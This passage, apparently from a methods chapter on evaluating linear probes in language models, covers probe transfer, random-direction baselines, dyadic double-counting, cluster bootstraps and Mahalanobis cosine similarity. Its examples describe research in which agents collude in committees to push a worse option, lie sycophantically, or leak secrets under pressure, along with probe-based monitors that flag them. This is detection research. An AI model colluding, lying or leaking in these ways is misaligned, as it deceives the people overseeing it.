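The penalty on large weights poses a similar problem. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes from one language model to another by rotating the activation space, using a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. They compared a logistic regression probe, whose penalty was tuned by cross-validation on the source model, with the difference between the two class averages. The latter is essentially the simple probe of the earlier sections and has no settings to tune. After transfer, the tuned probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, against 0.97 for the simple one. The tuned probe also scored lower on mathematics problems (0.70 against 0.78) and a truthfulness test (0.80 against 0.82). The two were level on a fourth task.

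A strong penalty pushes logistic regression towards the difference between class averages, whereas a weak one lets it use directions in which activations hardly vary. These directions match poorly between models, but cross-validation on the source model favours them because they help there. On the truthfulness test, the last increase in a comparable setting lowered the AUROC on the source model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised the AUROC after transfer from 0.81 to 0.82.

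These results concern transfer between models, which may differ from transfer between conditions. Alpman and Altun also trained probes on one set of harmful and harmless requests and tested them on XSTest in the same model. With more training data, cross-validation chose a weaker penalty, and the tuned probe's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.96, while the simple probe's score did not change. The loss is small but in the same direction as in the transfer between models.

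Thresholds transferred much worse. A cut-off set to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from another dataset gave 31% on XSTest's safe prompts. Even probes trained and used on the same model gave 27%, so most of the increase came from the change of text. When Alpman and Altun set the cut-off on half of 250 safe XSTest prompts, the false alarm rate on the other half was about 5%, as intended. This method requires target prompts known to be safe, so researchers who use it can no longer say that the probe works without labelled target data.

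With three or more conditions, researchers can tune for transfer while keeping the target unseen. To test transfer to condition D in the running example, they can choose the layer by its average score on the six transfer tests among A, B and C, then test that layer on D once. They should also leave the test negotiations out of this choice. With only two conditions, they can fix the settings beforehand, as Alpman and Altun did by reading every model at 60% of its depth, or set aside some of the target's items for tuning and report that they did so.

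Ying and colleagues chose their settings by cross-domain performance on some of their conditions, the five kinds of truth. They compared every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B, three kinds of probe and three ways of using the tokens, and chose layer 33, logistic regression and averaged tokens. The transfer scores among those five kinds are therefore slightly optimistic. The bias is probably small, since each kind has at least about 1,200 statements and the choice was based on many transfer tests at once.

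The paper does not list the lying datasets or the older honesty benchmarks among the data used for that choice, so it gives no reason to think their scores are inflated. The scores could be too low, because settings that suit the five kinds of truth may not suit lying. But a single probe trained on all conditions did well on all of them with the same settings, so layer 33 contains the necessary information. Another layer might still have allowed better transfer to lying, and the study's analysis of probe directions depends on the same choice.

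### Random directions and shuffled labels

An AUROC of 0.98 at one layer is less decisive than it sounds, because Yen found that random directions can also have high AUROCs. At layer 28, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same 170 claims. Sampling error cannot explain such a wide range, since scores assigned at random to that many claims would mostly give AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.59.

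The formula from the earlier sections suggests an explanation. For a probe whose direction has cosine c with the real signal,

AUROC = Φ(√2·s·c)

With a signal of s = 1.5 in ten effective dimensions, an ideal probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98. A random direction has a cosine between −0.60 and 0.60 with the ideal one in 95% of cases, which gives AUROCs from 0.10 to 0.90. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the study, where probes trained directly on the claims scored 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. When two classes are that easy to separate and the activations vary in few directions, almost any direction separates them to some extent, with either class scoring higher. In that case, a high transfer score is weak evidence that source and target share a mechanism.

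Yen therefore tested the probe at each of 21 layers against 2,000 random directions. With 21 tests, about one will fall below p = 0.05 by chance, so Yen applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20 and so on. After correction, the probe's result was significant only at layer 28, the last, and only when the random directions were uniform or followed the variation in the training activations. In those cases the correction raised the p-value from about 0.001 to between 0.01 and 0.03. When the directions followed the variation in the claims themselves, the corrected values were 0.15 and 0.19 on the study's two contrasts. Yen had decided before running the comparison that a claim of broad transfer required the probe to beat random directions at half the layers or more, so the claim failed.

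Shuffling labels is the more familiar check, and what it tests depends on which labels the researchers shuffle. Jeon and colleagues shuffled the training labels and refitted a simple baseline 500 times on a task with eight emotions. The shuffled fits had average scores of 0.117 to 0.118, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for the real fits. None of the 500 matched the real fit, so the p-value was 1/501, or 0.002. This shows that the baseline learned something from the true labels.

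The quicker test that shuffles only the test labels cannot detect item memory and is also slightly too lenient. In Korkmaz's simulations without any signal or leak, it gave false positives in 7.8% of cases instead of 5%, and in 10.5% with 100 features.

If researchers chose the layer by its score, they have to repeat the choice each time they shuffle the labels, so that they compare the best real score with the best shuffled one. Yen did this with the test labels, and in 2,000 shuffles the best shuffled score never reached the best real score for either contrast. The test corrects for the choice of layer, but it only rules out that the scores are unrelated to the labels, and many random directions would pass it too.

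The number of shuffles also limits which results can be significant after correction. Yen's comparison with probes trained on shuffled labels used 100 draws, so no p-value could be below 1/101. The correction multiplies this minimum by 21, giving 0.21, so no layer could have been significant. At least 420 draws would have been needed.

### Reporting the better of two signs

Some researchers report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, arguing that a probe with a reversed sign still contains the information. This uses the test labels to choose the sign. If a probe has no signal and a measurement error of 0.03, its reported score averages 0.52 instead of 0.50, and the best of 32 independent layers reaches about 0.57.

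In transfer tests the effect can be far larger, because directions unrelated to the source concept can score well above or below 0.5. In the example with ten dimensions, random directions average 0.50 with their signs fixed and 0.69 with the better sign. On Yen's other contrast, the probe's AUROC at layer 11 was 0.18. Reversing the sign would give a seemingly good 0.82, even though 0.18 is within the range of random directions. Yen's p-values avoid this problem because they are based on distance from 0.5 for both the probe and the random directions.

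A reversed sign can also be the finding. If Ying and colleagues had reported 0.72 instead of 0.28 for the probe trained on expectation-inverted lying, they would have hidden the reversal. Researchers who want to use a reversed probe can determine its sign from a few labelled target items, exclude those items from the test, and report that the probe needed them.

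## Two agents from one interaction counted as two observations

Dyadic double-counting means treating the two members of a dyad, or pair, as independent observations. When two agents talk to each other, researchers can save activations from both, so 100 negotiations in the running example provide activations from 200 agents. Those 200 agents are not independent, because the two parties to each negotiation read the same messages, respond to each other and share an outcome. If something about the used-boat deal raises the probe's deception score for the buyer, it will probably raise the seller's score too.

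This mistake causes two problems, the first of which is leakage. If the researchers group the rows by agent, all five turns of one agent stay in the same fold, but with five folds, about 80% of agents still have their partner in the training data. Both partners have the same label in the running example, so a probe that recognises the negotiation gets the label right, and the score is too high.

The other harm is false precision, which can occur without leakage. If researchers train a probe on other data and test it on 100 new two-agent negotiations, the score is sound, but an error bar that treats the 200 agents as independent is usually too narrow. Splitting the data by negotiation prevents leakage from inflating the score, and calculating the error bar by negotiation corrects its width, but neither step solves both problems.

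### How much a second agent adds

Let every row's score have variance σ², and let any two rows from the same trial have correlation ρ. The average of m rows from one trial then has variance

(1/m²)·(mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) = (σ²/m)·(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent rows would give σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size from the first section, and multiplying a naive error bar by its square root gives the correct one. For 100 trials and ρ = 0.8, the results are as follows:

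| Rows saved per trial | Total rows | Design effect | Effective sample size | Correct error bar ÷ naive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn from each agent | 200 | 1.8 | 111 | 1.34 |
| All ten turns | 1,000 | 8.2 | 122 | 2.86 |

The second agent adds the equivalent of 11 observations to the first agent's 100, and the other 800 rows add another 11. No number of turns could raise the total above 100/0.8 = 125. The extra rows therefore make the naive error bar much narrower but add little information.

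Researchers have to estimate ρ separately for deceptive and honest trials. If they pool the two classes, the difference between the classes counts as similarity between partners. For example, if the class averages lie 2σ apart and the classes are equally large, the pooled correlation is 0.5 even when partners with the same label are independent. The formula is exact for averages but approximate for AUROC, which depends on ranks.

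### When one partner is honest and the other deceptive

Now suppose that one party misstates a fact in each of the 100 negotiations while the other is honest. The researchers save one turn per agent and want to know how much higher the deceptive agents score on average. Within one negotiation, the difference between the two scores has variance

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Whatever the partners have in common cancels out of the difference, so a positive correlation now makes the estimate more precise. For σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, these are the standard errors of the difference between the deceptive and honest averages:

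| Labels within a negotiation | Treating 200 rows as independent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents have the same label | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| One agent is deceptive, the other honest | 0.141 | 0.063 |

The naive error bar is too narrow in the first design and more than twice as wide as it should be in the second. In the second design, a true difference of 0.2 would be 3.2 correct standard errors from zero but only 1.4 naive ones, so the researchers might dismiss it as noise.

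The AUROC also depends on which agents the researchers compare. If deceptive agents score one σ higher on average, comparing them with honest agents from all negotiations gives an AUROC of 0.76. Comparing each deceptive agent only with its own partner gives 0.94, because this removes differences between negotiations. The 0.76 applies to a monitor that uses one threshold for every conversation, and the 0.94 to one that only has to identify which of two agents is lying.

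Opposite labels also reverse the effect of leakage. Splitting such data by agent lowers the score, as it does for matched pairs.

### Leaving out one dyad at a time

Researchers prevent leakage between partners by holding out whole interactions. Chowdhury (2026) did this in *Predicting Cognitive Load from Speech and Interaction Dynamics in Dyadic Conversations*, using recordings of 53 pairs of people who worked together over video calls. Each pair completed up to nine tasks, and after each task both people rated how demanding it had been. The study used a neural network to predict these ratings from their speech.

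Chowdhury combined the two speakers' recordings of each task, which turned 950 recordings into 475 samples. This kept partners together within a task, but a random split would still have put other tasks by the same pair in the training data. Leave-one-dyad-out cross-validation prevents that too:

1. Set aside everything from one pair, usually nine tasks with two speakers each.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of every speech feature on the other 52 pairs, and use them to rescale all the data.
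3. Train the network on those 52 pairs.
4. Predict both people's ratings for the pair set aside.
5. Repeat with the next pair, 53 times in all.

The best result was for time pressure, where predictions from features such as overlapping speech and changes of speaker had a concordance correlation of 0.51 with the ratings (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Chowdhury did not run a random split for comparison, so the study does not show how much leakage would have raised the score. All pairs did the same nine tasks, so leaving a pair out of training tests the network on new people but not on new tasks. Chowdhury raises the possibility that the network may have partly recognised the task rather than the strain it caused.

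Chowdhury also used the dyad as the unit when comparing a neural network with a random forest. For time pressure, the network's advantage varied too much between dyads to be reliable. The network averaged 0.41 and the random forest 0.33, each with a standard deviation of only 0.01 over repeated training runs, but a paired test across the 53 dyads gave p = 0.21, or p = 0.41 after correction for testing two kinds of rating.

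Five grouped folds would also keep partners together, and would need five fits per run instead of 53. Leaving out one dyad at a time gives each model more training data, which helps when there are few dyads. But when each dyad has a single label, leaving one out also shifts the class balance of the training data against that label. Austin and colleagues found this bias in leave-one-out cross-validation. Dyads with one honest and one deceptive agent avoid it, because leaving out a dyad removes the same number of rows from each class.

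### New pairs of familiar people

In *Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?*, Malik, Doryab and colleagues (2020) show how the same row of features can appear in both training and test data when a pair is counted twice. They tried to predict friendships among 48 members of a student fraternity from how often their phones were near each other and how close they were. Each person reported his friends separately, so a pair had two labels, one for each direction. But the distance between two phones is the same in both directions, so both labels had the same features.

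If Alex and Ben call each other friends, a split that treats their two reports as separate observations can put one in the training set and the other, an identical row with the same label, in the test set. If only Alex reports a friendship, the two rows are still identical but have opposite labels, so training on one misleads the classifier about the other.

Malik and colleagues tested their classifier with three ways of assigning data to folds. Unrestricted assignment places each reported tie in a fold independently, which suits applications where the same people and pairs will appear again. Dyadic assignment keeps all reports about a pair in one fold, in both directions and from all three surveys, which tests the classifier on new pairs. Temporal block assignment splits the data by period, to test whether the classifier still works when the way people meet changes over time. Malik and colleagues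 report that their classifier performed 30% above a random baseline and was robust both to new pairs and to variation over time.

Assigning whole pairs to training or testing still allows Alex to appear in training with Ben and in testing with Carl. To test on new people, researchers must exclude both members of every test pair from the training data. For example, 48 people form 1,128 possible pairs. Holding out eight people leaves 780 pairs for training and 28 for testing, and the 320 pairs that combine a held-out person with a training person belong in neither set. Researchers face the same choice between holding out pairs and holding out individuals if they pair language-model agents from a fixed set of personas or fine-tuned models in many combinations.

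### Resampling whole interactions

The cluster bootstrap gives an error bar without an estimate of ρ. In the running example, it would work as follows:

1. Score every row once with a probe that had no row from that negotiation in its training data.
2. Draw 100 negotiations at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Take all ten rows of each drawn negotiation, as many times as the draw included it, and calculate the AUROC.
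4. Repeat the second and third steps 1,000 times or more.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these AUROCs as the 95% interval.

An ordinary bootstrap draws 1,000 individual rows instead. Each resample has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing all ten rows of a given negotiation, so nearly every resample contains all 100 negotiations. A cluster bootstrap leaves out about 37 negotiations each time, so it shows how the result would vary with a different set of negotiations, which the ordinary bootstrap hardly tests.

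Because both partners are included or left out together, the method widens the interval when positively correlated partners share a label and narrows it when they have opposite labels. It becomes unreliable with only a handful of interactions. Because it reuses saved scores, it also leaves out the variation that would come from training the probe on different data.

Clustering sometimes makes almost no difference to the confidence interval. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen compared 67 claims in which the model had contradicted its source with a much larger number of legitimate claims. The 67 claims concerned 63 people. Resampling by person gave a 95% interval of 0.866 to 0.939 for the AUROC, and resampling by claim gave 0.863 to 0.940.

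The design effect explains why. If four people each supplied two of the 67 claims and the rest supplied one, the positive class's contribution to the error bar would grow by only about 6%, even if each person's two claims were perfectly correlated. The legitimate claims came in larger groups, but there were so many of them that they probably added little uncertainty. Group size matters as much as correlation, though. In Chowdhury's data, each pair supplied about 18 recordings, so a correlation of just 0.2 would reduce the 950 recordings to the equivalent of 217 independent ones.

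### Groups of four in NARCBench

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduced NARCBench, a benchmark in which language-model agents work in groups of four. Its core set has 50 scenarios from 17 domains, such as medicine, finance and sports. In each, a committee discusses two options and votes. The researchers ran every scenario once with four honest agents and once with two of the four colluding, having first agreed in private to push the worse option.

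Colluders sometimes ignored their instructions, so the researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for the assigned option and their messages showed coordination. They trained the probe to separate colluding from honest agents within those runs, using each agent's activation at the end of its public messages, averaged over three rounds. With one row per agent, the 36 runs give 72 colluding and 72 honest rows.

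For cross-validation, the researchers held out one domain at a time and trained on the other 16. The paper does not state outright that all agents from a run stay together, but they must, because every scenario belongs to a single domain. For the same reason, a scenario's collusion run and honest run stay on the same side of the split. The procedure as described therefore has no leakage between partners. For the transfer tests, the researchers trained on the whole core part and tested on separate runs with other tasks, including code review and blackjack.

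The benchmark also treats each run as one observation instead of counting its four agents separately. The researchers combine the agents' activations or probe scores into one score per run, such as the highest of the four, or the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two. They then compute the AUROC for separating collusion runs from honest runs.

The difference is substantial in the smaller tests. One set of tasks, about building and deploying software, had four usable collusion runs and six honest ones for the model Qwen3-32B. The five detection methods had AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.73. With so few runs, the AUROC of a method with no signal has a standard deviation of about 0.20, so none of the five results differs reliably from chance. If every agent were given its run's label and all 40 agents were treated as independent, the apparent standard deviation would fall to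 0.09, and both 0.28 and 0.73 would look significant.

If researchers instead wanted to measure how well the probe separates individual colluders from honest agents, the direction of the error would depend on two correlations. Let r be the correlation between agents with the same role and q the correlation between a colluder and an honest agent. The difference between the two colluders' average and the two honest agents' average then has variance

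σ²(1 + r − 2q)

Treating all four agents as independent gives a variance of σ², so the naive error bar is too narrow if r is more than twice q and too wide if r is less than twice q. With r = 0.8, the correct error bar is 1.18 times the naive one when q = 0.2 and 0.77 times when q = 0.6. All four agents read the public discussion, which raises both correlations, but only the colluders share a private conversation, which may raise r further.

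Dependence between agents also affects the benchmark's statistical theory. The researchers derive two of their group scores by assuming that the agents' probe scores are independent, which they acknowledge will generally be false. The AUROCs do not depend on this assumption because they come from comparing actual runs, but a theoretical alarm threshold does. If each honest agent exceeds the threshold 1.3% of the time, four independent agents would cause a false alarm in 5% of runs, while four perfectly correlated agents would do so in 1.3%.

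The paper gives 95% bootstrap intervals for some results but doesn't specify what the researchers resampled. Each run has one score, so resampling scores would be the same as resampling runs, which is what the claim requires.

The dependence is more obvious in another of the paper's tests, where two agents repeatedly judged each other's work and sometimes approved work they couldn't check. Each of the 48 runs had ten rounds, and the researchers labelled a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded. This counts each pair once per round, but it still yields 480 observations from 48 runs.

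The best method had an AUROC of 0.728, with a reported standard deviation of 0.006. Even with 480 independent rounds, the sampling error would be about 0.023, so the reported standard deviation cannot include the uncertainty from which runs were sampled. If collusion persisted through whole runs and scores within a run correlated at 0.3, the sampling error would be about 0.044. The result would still be well above chance, but much less precise than reported.

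### Comparing calls from the same scenario and round

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another, its colleague, for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token. The probe read only the agent under pressure, so the two agents could not count as two observations. Each row of data came from one call, a request to the model for a reply or an action, and the probe predicted whether that call would leak the secret.

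Calls from one episode are still related, and some episodes were variants or reruns of others. Raghav grouped related episodes into families and kept each family on one side of every split. During development, he also trained on five scenarios and tested on the sixth. The final test used new episodes from familiar scenarios.

Leaks tended to happen in early rounds, so a probe that detected only the round number could have scored well. Raghav therefore compared each leaking call only with non-leaking calls from the same scenario and round, calculated an AUROC for each group, and averaged these weighted by the number of leaks. If one group has one leak and an AUROC of 0.6, and another has three leaks and an AUROC of 0.9, the result is (1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9)/4 = 0.825. A score that depends only on the scenario and round has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 under this method.

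NARCBench compares runs across scenarios, but its design gives nearly the same protection because every scenario has an honest run and all but 14 also have a collusion run. The researchers discarded the collusion runs for those 14. With these runs missing, a score that depended only on the scenario could reach an AUROC of at most (14 + 36/2)/50 = 0.64, far below the 1.00 that most of the methods reached on the core part.

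Raghav's stricter comparison discards many rows, because a group needs both kinds of call. In the final test on Qwen3-32B, only 457 of 1,825 calls remained, including all 38 leaks. Calls from the same episode also fall into different groups in different rounds, so comparing within groups does not make the rows independent. For the error bars, Raghav resampled whole families 1,000 times. The AUROC was 0.98, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.00. On the other model, gpt-oss-20b, a probe that read the model's private reasoning scored 0.91, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.99 from 26 leaks.

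The dependence between calls also changes how often a monitor would interrupt a harmless agent. Raghav set the alarm threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret. Episodes in which the target refused throughout had a median of 23 calls. If alarms were independent, about 69% of such episodes would contain at least one (1 − 0.95²³). Only 59% did, because alarms clustered in the same episodes.

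An overseer who stops an agent at the first alarm therefore has to measure false alarms per episode. At the original threshold, the probe caught 82% of leaking calls. At a threshold strict enough to interrupt only about one in twenty refusing episodes, the probe caught 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak. Raghav chose that threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off, so the 26% may be optimistic.

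## Pairs of conditions counted as independent results

Pairs can also be double-counted in the transfer matrix, where each pair consists of two conditions instead of two agents. The K(K − 1) transfer scores come from only K independent conditions. With K = 10, there are 90 scores, one in each direction for each of the 45 pairs. A researcher who averages these scores, or correlates them with another property of the pairs, may calculate the error bar as if the scores came from 90 separate experiments.

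These experiments reuse the same ten conditions. The cell for training on A and testing on B shares a condition with 33 of the other 89 cells: 16 involve A but not B, 16 involve B but not A, and one trains on B and tests on A. If the labels in B are unreliable, all nine scores for tests on B will tend to fall together. If the probe trained on A relies on a cue that exists only in A, all nine of its transfer scores will be lower.

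### The error bar of an average

Suppose that the score for training on condition i and testing on condition j is

score = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij

where μ is the overall level, a_i describes how good condition i is for training, b_j how easy condition j is to test on, and e_ij is an independent error specific to the cell. The average of all K(K − 1) scores has variance

Var(a + b)/K + Var(e)/(K(K − 1))

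Errors in single cells average out over the number of cells, but condition effects average out only over the number of conditions. Suppose the condition effects a and b and the cell error e are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 0.05. With ten conditions, the correct standard error of the average is 0.023, while treating the 90 cells as independent gives 0.009. The 90 cells give the same precision as about 14 independent cells. With 20 conditions there are 380 cells, and the naive standard error halves to 0.004, but the correct one falls only to 0.016.

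The larger error bar shows how much the average would vary if the researchers drew different sets of ten conditions. Researchers making claims only about their own ten conditions don't need it. For them, a and b are fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the items, which they can resample as whole units across the matrix.

### The same pair entered twice

To explain why some pairs of conditions transfer well, many transfer studies also correlate the transfer score with the similarity of the two probes. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is the same for A and B as for B and A. If the transfer score is also averaged over both directions, a table with one row per ordered pair contains every observation twice.

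Copying each observation leaves the correlation unchanged but makes it look more certain. A correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.004 with n = 90 and about 0.045 with n = 45. If the researchers keep the two transfer scores separate, the second direction adds some information, but the two observations still have the same similarity value and come from the same two datasets.

Pairs that share a condition are still dependent after the duplicates are removed, so even the p-value of 0.045 is usually too small. In an extreme case, each condition has one number for similarity and another for transfer, and a pair's similarity and transfer score are the sums of its two conditions' numbers. The correlation over the 45 pairs then exactly equals the correlation over the ten conditions. With ten independent points, a correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of 0.40.

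Economists make the same distinction for trade between countries. Graham (2019), in *Dyadic Regression*, points out that some researchers group the two directions of each pair, so that Japan's exports to the United States can be related to American exports to Japan. This grouping still treats Japan's exports to the United States and to Canada as unrelated, although an undervalued yen would raise both.

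### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying and colleagues, whose transfer matrix for Llama-3.3-70B appeared in the first section, report the most striking correlation of this kind. They propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from one that works in all domains to others that work in only one domain.

One of their hardest conditions is sycophantic lying. The model first answers a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics on its own. It then receives the question again, preceded by the biography of an expert who prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the expert's answer, the reply counts as a lie. The matching honest example uses the same question and biography, but the expert agrees with the model's original answer. Probes trained on other domains had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic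 and expectation-inverted lying.

To show that general and specific directions coexist, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. After they removed the general directions, probes trained on a single domain still worked well in that domain but were near chance in others. In another experiment, they erased only the information that predicts one type of truth. The remaining probes then transferred to some domains and failed on others, as they would if some directions had intermediate generality.

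Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes trained on four types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They conclude that the later training moved sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods. The pattern also appeared in a smaller Llama model and, with a stronger penalty on large weights, in two Qwen models. All five comparisons use the same kind of sycophancy data, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of sycophancy.

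A general direction may also be useful for detection without controlling what the model does. When the researchers added directions to Llama-8B's activations on 1,024 factual questions, the domain-specific ones slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

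Ordinary cosine similarity explained the matrix of transfer scores poorly. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with transfer scores as different as 0.99 (definitional to empirical truth) and 0.60 (sycophantic lying to definitional truth). Llama-70B's activations have 8,192 entries, but in these data they vary mainly in fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining directions and still rank the same texts in almost the same order.

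Ying and colleagues therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary:

MCS(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weight vectors of probes trained on A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test condition B. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the first coordinate of the activations has variance 9, the second has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, then the numerator is 9 − 1 = 8, both square roots are √10, and the MCS is 0.8.

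A probe's score is a weighted sum of the entries, so w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and MCS is the ordinary correlation between those scores. Because Σ comes from the test condition, the MCS for A to B generally differs from the MCS for B to A, although the two directions share both probes and both datasets.

Each point in the study is a pair of datasets, with a probe trained on one and tested on the other. At layer 33, which the researchers had chosen for its cross-domain scores, a straight line through the points predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

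### Why the points lie on a line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, showed mathematically why the fit is so close. Let s be the distance between the average scores of the two classes in the target condition, divided by the standard deviation within a class. The proof assumes equally large classes and normally distributed scores within each. It then has three steps:

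1. The source probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2), the formula from the earlier sections.
2. The variance of its scores over all target rows is the variance within classes plus a quarter of the squared distance between the class averages.
3. The reference probe, trained on target labels, is the direction that separates the two target classes best. If z is its own value of s, inserting these quantities into the definition gives

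MCS = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When z is large, this becomes s/√(4 + s²). AUROC and MCS are then both S-shaped functions of the same quantity s, and their curves nearly cancel when one is plotted against the other. In the middle, AUROC rises by 1/√π ≈ 0.564 for each unit of MCS:

| s | MCS | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
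| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The proof does not depend on how the source probe was trained or on any property of language models, so results for any direction should fall near this line. The original study's simulations on artificial data had already given R² values of 0.957 to 0.999.

The follow-up guards against overfitting by splitting the target data into halves. One half supplies the covariance matrix and the reference probe, and the other supplies the source probe's AUROC. Ying and colleagues repeated the analysis in eight settings, including three further layers of Llama-70B, where R² was 0.963 to 0.990. The other five were:

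| Model and concept | Datasets | Ordered pairs, without the diagonal | R² with MCS | R² with ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, truthfulness | 10 | 90 | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-8B, truthfulness | 10 | 90 | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen-7B, truthfulness | 7 | 42 | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Llama-70B, gender | 6 | 30 | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-70B, general language tasks | 8 | 56 | 0.936 | 0.057 |

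The reference probe needs target labels, as the paper acknowledges, so MCS cannot yet predict transfer to an unlabelled condition. The measured values of z were all above 22, whereas a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on new rows has an s of only about 3.3. Each training half has at most about 2,000 rows, which is fewer than the number of entries in an activation, so the reference probe can fit the labels of those rows almost perfectly, in which case its scores are nearly a copy of the labels.

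In that limit, s/√(4 + s²) equals the correlation between the source probe's scores and the target labels. The analysis therefore nearly measures the same transfer twice, as a correlation with the labels in one half of the target data and as an AUROC in the other, so the agreement between the two measures is unsurprising.

### What a high R² over dependent pairs can show

An R² of 0.98 indicates a close fit to the pairs in the study, even though the pairs are not independent. Entering every pair twice would not change it. The relationship is also unlikely to be an artefact of counting the pairs as independent, since even ten independent points with that R² would give a p-value below 0.000001. The comparison with ordinary cosine similarity is also informative, because both measures are tested on the same pairs.

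The number of pairs matters much more for moderate correlations. Ying and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ordinary cosine similarity and transfer AUROC had a correlation of 0.59. That correlation would have a p-value of about 0.00002 with 45 independent pairs, but 0.07 with ten independent points.

The 90 points cannot give the precision of 90 independent tests on new conditions. In the follow-up's failure cases, where z is small, the slope of the line depends on z, which is a property of the target condition. All the cells in one column therefore follow the same curve, while a new target would have a different one. In simulations with z between 0.1 and 2, the fit was tight for each target, but R² fell to 0.666 across all targets. More source probes would add points to each column without showing how much the slope varies between targets.

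Other departures from the theory weakened the fit. R² fell to 0.84 in simulations with unbalanced classes. On the truthfulness data, it fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was the difference between class averages, and to 0.83 when the researchers used only the covariance within classes.

The follow-up gives 95% bootstrap intervals for the slopes but doesn't specify what the researchers resampled. If they resampled single pairs, the intervals are probably too narrow. Most of the slopes lie slightly below 0.564, as the theory predicts. This agreement with a value derived in advance is better evidence than the width of the intervals.

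Diagonal cells can distort such a fit more than dependence does. There, the source and reference probes are the same, so their similarity is 1, and the AUROC is high because the training and test data come from the same condition. Suppose 90 off-diagonal cells have an average similarity of 0.3 and an average AUROC of 0.7, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 and a correlation of 0.30. Adding ten diagonal cells with a similarity of 1 and an AUROC of 0.98 raises the correlation to 0.64.

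The original study describes each point as a probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which suggests that the fit excludes the diagonal. The follow-up also refers to pairs of source and target datasets but does not explicitly state that it excludes the diagonal. Including the diagonal would barely change its result, because the off-diagonal points already lie close to the line. A study with a weaker correlation should exclude the diagonal and report that it did.

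### A standard error that allows for shared conditions

Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2015), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, derived a standard error for regressions on pairs. Let x_d be the similarity in cell d minus the average similarity, and e_d the residual, which is the vertical distance of the cell from the fitted line. The estimated variance of the slope is

V = Σ_d Σ_d′ x_d·x_d′·e_d·e_d′ / (Σ_d x_d²)²

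For each cell d, the inner sum runs over d and all cells that share at least one condition with it. Treating cells as independent would keep only the terms with d′ = d. The additional terms are mostly positive if cells with a common condition tend to have similar values of x and lie on the same side of the line. If x has no such pattern, the correction makes little difference. The same formula works for an average instead of a slope, with every x_d equal to 1 and e_d equal to the distance from the average.

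Researchers can compute V with ordinary software by combining simpler estimates:

V = Σ_i V_i − V_pair − (K − 2)·V_0

V_i treats all cells that involve condition i as one cluster and every other cell as independent. V_pair clusters only the two directions of each pair, and V_0 treats every cell as independent. The subtractions are needed because the sum over conditions counts each pair's cluster twice and each single-cell term K times.

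This estimator needs many conditions. In an invented example, condition A contributes 0.2 to the score of every pair it belongs to, and every other condition contributes 0.4. Pairs with A therefore score 0.6 and all others 0.8. Because the contributions simply add up, the standard error of the average can also be calculated directly from them, as 2 × their standard deviation / √K:

| Conditions | Pairs | Average score | Standard error, independent pairs | Standard error, dyadic-robust | Standard error, from contributions |
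|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.76 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.100 |

The dyadic-robust estimate recovers most of the missing uncertainty with ten conditions but none with four. Aronow and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 20 to 150 units and consider it reliable once there are about 50 to 100. Transfer studies with ten conditions have far fewer, so their dyadic-robust error bars are rough and probably too narrow.

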